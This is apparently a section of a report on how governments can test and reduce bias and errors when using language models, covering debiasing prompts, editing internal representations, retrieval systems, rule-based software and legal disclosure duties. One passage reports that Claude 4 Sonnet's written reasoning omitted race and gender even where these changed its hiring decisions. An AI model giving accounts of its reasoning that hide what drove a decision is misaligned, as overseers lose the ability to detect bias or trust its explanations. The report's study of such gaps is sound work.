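Removing group membership may also hide a relevant need, such as a claim for a benefit reserved for single mothers. A government website in Tlaxcala, Mexico, has a safeguard against this. Cruz Degante (2026), in *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration*, describes how the site's search could drift towards welfare programmes when someone wrote "I am a woman and I want to register my trademark". The software now deletes such introductions unless the rest of the question contains one of 22 protected terms, such as "scholarship" or "disability".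 Someone who describes a need without using one of these terms could still lose a relevant fact.

### Telling the model not to discriminate

Adding an instruction against bias to a prompt takes almost no effort, and Tamkin and colleagues found that some wordings greatly reduced the gaps in Claude 2.0's decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still work in more realistic hiring prompts. They changed the names on real CVs and tried four such instructions.

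The instructions worked when the prompt was simple. The researchers then added details a recruiter might include, such as the company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences in interview rates rose to as much as 12%, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Mistral's racial gap, for example, grew from 2% to 11%.

The effect of each added detail was hard to predict. When the prompt described Meta's culture and allowed only a yes or no answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6% to 9%. Asking for reasoning first removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10%.

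Claude 4 Sonnet's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender for 63 CVs where changing the candidate's group changed its decision, so reading it would not have revealed the bias. Tan and colleagues also found that asking for a short explanation was an unreliable remedy, since it helped some models and made others worse.

An agency's prompt would contain comparable details about its rules, aims and budget. The hiring results can't show how large a gap those details would cause in a benefits decision, but they are a good reason to test an instruction inside the full prompt that officials will use.

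The test should also check how many people the model approves. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tried several instructions on two small models that judged university and job applications. Their bias score runs from 0, when the model treats all races alike, to 50. Telling Gemma 2B not to discriminate raised its score for university admissions from 13.5 to 19.6. Telling it to disregard affirmative action lowered the score to 0, but only because the model rejected every applicant.

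### Editing the model's internal representations

A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. Karvonen and Marks compared the average lists for prompts about different groups to find a direction that tracks race and another that tracks gender. They then moved every applicant to the midpoint between the groups along each direction:

edited v = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the original list of numbers, u is the direction, v · u is the position of v along u, and b is the midpoint. Suppose white candidates average 4 along the race direction and Black candidates average 2. The edit sets every candidate's value along that direction to 3 and leaves the other directions unchanged.

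The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5% in every test of the four edited models, and usually to below 1%. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. The directions used in the edit were found using the invented scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues' study, but the edit also worked on real CVs. It lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

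Nguyen and Tan had less success with a related method. It reduced Gemma's bias by 37% to 57%, but an edit learned from one prompt format could fail with another. The two studies used different models and found the directions in different ways, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

Editing also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which an agency usually lacks if it rents a commercial model. The edit works the same way whether or not a person's group is relevant to the decision. If a woman seeks asylum because she fears persecution for her sex, the edit might make the model give less weight to her sex, which is central to her claim. The hiring tests included no such cases.

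A model can produce fair results while still representing race internally. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary draft on mortgage decisions, describes models that treated applicants alike whatever their names suggested about race. The researchers could still change decisions by feeding the models' internal information about race back in at certain points. That takes deliberate interference, so it isn't evidence of unfair decisions in normal use. But the researchers could also reintroduce bias by refining the prompt or retraining a small part of the model, so an agency should repeat its tests after such changes.

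### Supplying local rules and data

The obvious remedy for context blindness is to add the missing fact to the prompt. In a very small test on Johannesburg, some models' choices moved closer to a local expert's when the prompt named the city and asked them to consider it. For national budgets, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán propose putting reference spending figures in the prompt or fine-tuning a model on real budgets, but they tested neither. A model given Spain's usual pension share might just copy it, so a trial should also change a local fact and check whether the model's budget changes. Fine-tuning on past local decisions could also teach a model local prejudices along with local knowledge.

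Another approach is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. The Tlaxcala website uses it to answer questions about 1,143 state procedures. The software offers a menu of options when a question is vague, and declines to answer when a question concerns a service outside the state's powers. Almost 13% of real questions were about such services, which were federal or municipal.

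Cruz Degante, who designed the system, tested it on 200 questions and had two independent analysts audit 380 real ones. It resolved 51.5% of the test questions at once and would have resolved 93% if everyone who saw a menu had continued. In live use, however, 53.3% of people left after seeing a menu. If the same share had left in the test, the system would have resolved:

51.5% + (93% − 51.5%) × (1 − 0.533) = about 71%

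The system answered 89% of the real questions with fixed templates, and a language model wrote the other 40 answers. Software checked that any fee in those 40 answers appeared in the retrieved official record. The analysts found no invented fees, though with only 40 answers the true rate could be as high as 8.8%. The check also can't detect a real fee taken from the record for the wrong procedure.

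Retrieval can create a new inequality if it works best for people who know the official terms. Sapru (2026), in *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap*, wrote 25 questions about US benefits in both official and everyday language. One version might ask about "LIHEAP crisis assistance" and the other say "my heat is about to get shut off". A standard keyword search put the right rule among its top five results for all 25 official questions, but only 11 of the everyday ones.

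Adding a list that translates everyday terms into official ones raised the figure from 11 to 20. This is probably a best case, because the same process produced both the list and the questions. Sapru tested only methods that depend on matching words, so search tools that compare meanings might do better. The study didn't compare groups of real users. Still, an agency could easily repeat the test with questions from its own claimants. Sapru recommends that a large gap block a system's release.

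### Asking more than once

Averaging repeated runs reduces random variation. If the runs are independent, the uncertainty in their average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. DeepSeek's health share for Spain had a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, so averaging six runs would reduce the uncertainty to about 2.3 points but cost six times as much as a single run.

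Averaging a model's answers can't correct a preference that appears in every run. GPT-4o's average budget for Spain would still allocate much less to pensions than Claude's, however many budgets an official averaged.

A model can also make the same mistake every time. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested rules with nested exceptions, such as a fee that everyone must pay except students, unless the student works full-time. Claude Opus 4.6 judged 61 of 68 cases correctly under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. When the seven failed cases were run ten more times each, it gave no correct answers in 70 attempts. A prompt that targeted the error reduced wrongful refusals from seven to four but introduced 20 wrongful approvals.

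A month later, most of the failures had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. An unannounced change could also make a system worse, so an agency needs to rerun a fixed set of test cases regularly, even if it has changed nothing itself.

### Letting ordinary software apply the rules

A more reliable way to get consistent decisions is to use the model to extract facts from a file and ordinary software to apply the rules. *PeerCoPilot* (2025) describes an assistant for behavioural health organisations that uses GPT-4 to extract details such as age, monthly income and savings, then applies hand-written formulas to assess eligibility for benefits.

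When a language model extracts the facts of a case and a formula makes the decision, the same facts always produce the same answer, but those facts may be wrong. If the model records a weekly wage of $400 as monthly income, the formula will make the same wrong decision every time. Someone also has to update the formulas whenever the law changes. However, officials can check a handful of extracted facts more easily than a page of reasoning.

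Simpson and colleagues work for a company that sells a system of this kind, in which a language model helps write the rules and other software applies them. The system answered all 225 of their scenarios correctly, but this shows little about the quality of the rules, because the software was following the specification that defined the correct answers. The system was also significantly more accurate than three leading language models on 949 legal questions from an outside collection, which is stronger evidence. But on 43 cases about a real rule, the English-language requirement in UK immigration law, leading models scored 100%.

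Software can also check the reasons for a decision after an official has made it. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2025) used a language model to turn California's food aid rules into formal logic. It then compared the rules with the agency's explanations in 50 appeal cases, using a solver, a program that tests whether statements can all be true together. The solver found legal faults in explanations that looked reasonable to human readers. A failed check means the stated reason doesn't justify the decision, though the decision may still be right.

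Fixed rules suit criteria with clear limits, such as savings below a certain amount. They can't determine whether an asylum seeker's fear is well founded, and a bad rule can produce consistently bad decisions.

### Duties to test and publish

Voluntary trials have produced little evidence about how the results of live systems differ between groups. Legal duties could produce more, but an agency may be able to meet one duty by assessing a tool privately and another by publishing a description of it, without releasing error rates by group.

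The EU's AI Act treats AI for decisions on public benefits and asylum as high-risk. Tripathy and Buckmann say the Act emphasises measures to detect, prevent and mitigate bias, and they argue that testing only a model's outputs would not be enough. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

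In the UK, the equality duty requires public bodies to consider how their work affects people with different protected characteristics, such as race and sex. This duty is the Home Office's most direct reason to test its asylum tools for differences between groups, but the department has not released its equality assessment of the summarisation tool.

A separate register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub, is used for publication. In October 2026, Open Rights Group reported that neither asylum tool was on it. The group also found no effort to bring the tools into line with the AI Playbook, the government's guidance on using AI. The summarisation tool's prompts remain unpublished, and the department has released its data protection assessments only in redacted form.

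**US federal agencies** must report how they manage the risks of AI uses they label high-impact, though Brookings found that this information was often incomplete. Outsiders can learn from the agencies' public inventories that a system exists, but they would need its results for each demographic group to judge whether it is fair.

### Principles for use, and the case against it

Three researchers at Stellenbosch University in South Africa have proposed a broader set of practices for policymakers. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, published in July, set out five:

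| Principle | What policymakers should do |
|---|---|
| Control | Choose the task, model and data deliberately, and stay able to work without the model |
| Rigour | Check the output against original sources and human expertise |
| Accountability | Name a person who answers for each decision the model contributes to |
| Fairness | Look for groups and views the model has left out, and use other sources to include them |
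| Transparency | Disclose how they used the model, in more detail when it affected the substance |

Fourie and colleagues proposed this but did not test whether it improves decisions. The fairness principle would encourage policymakers to look for missing perspectives, but it doesn't call for measuring gaps between groups. Naming a person isn't enough if they have no power over the decision, as with the acting chair named on the letters cancelling the humanities grants.

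Open Rights Group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions. In its October report, the group asks the Home Office to suspend both asylum tools, help the applicants affected and commission an independent audit. It would accept AI again only after proper consultation and if the AI complied with the law and human rights.

MacQuillan rejects the use of AI in policymaking more fundamentally. He argues that AI finds patterns in the world as it is and so tends to preserve existing injustices. On this view, even more accurate models would give too little weight to what people know about their own lives. MacQuillan wants governments to rely less on large-scale computing and give more power to affected communities, for example through people's councils and popular assemblies.

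Some of MacQuillan's main examples, including Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, involved older automated systems, so they are weak evidence about language models. A ban would prevent errors like the missing facts in asylum summaries, but it would not remove the differences between officials that existed before the tools arrived. People's councils might give better advice on local needs, but they would also need testing and could not realistically read every asylum file.
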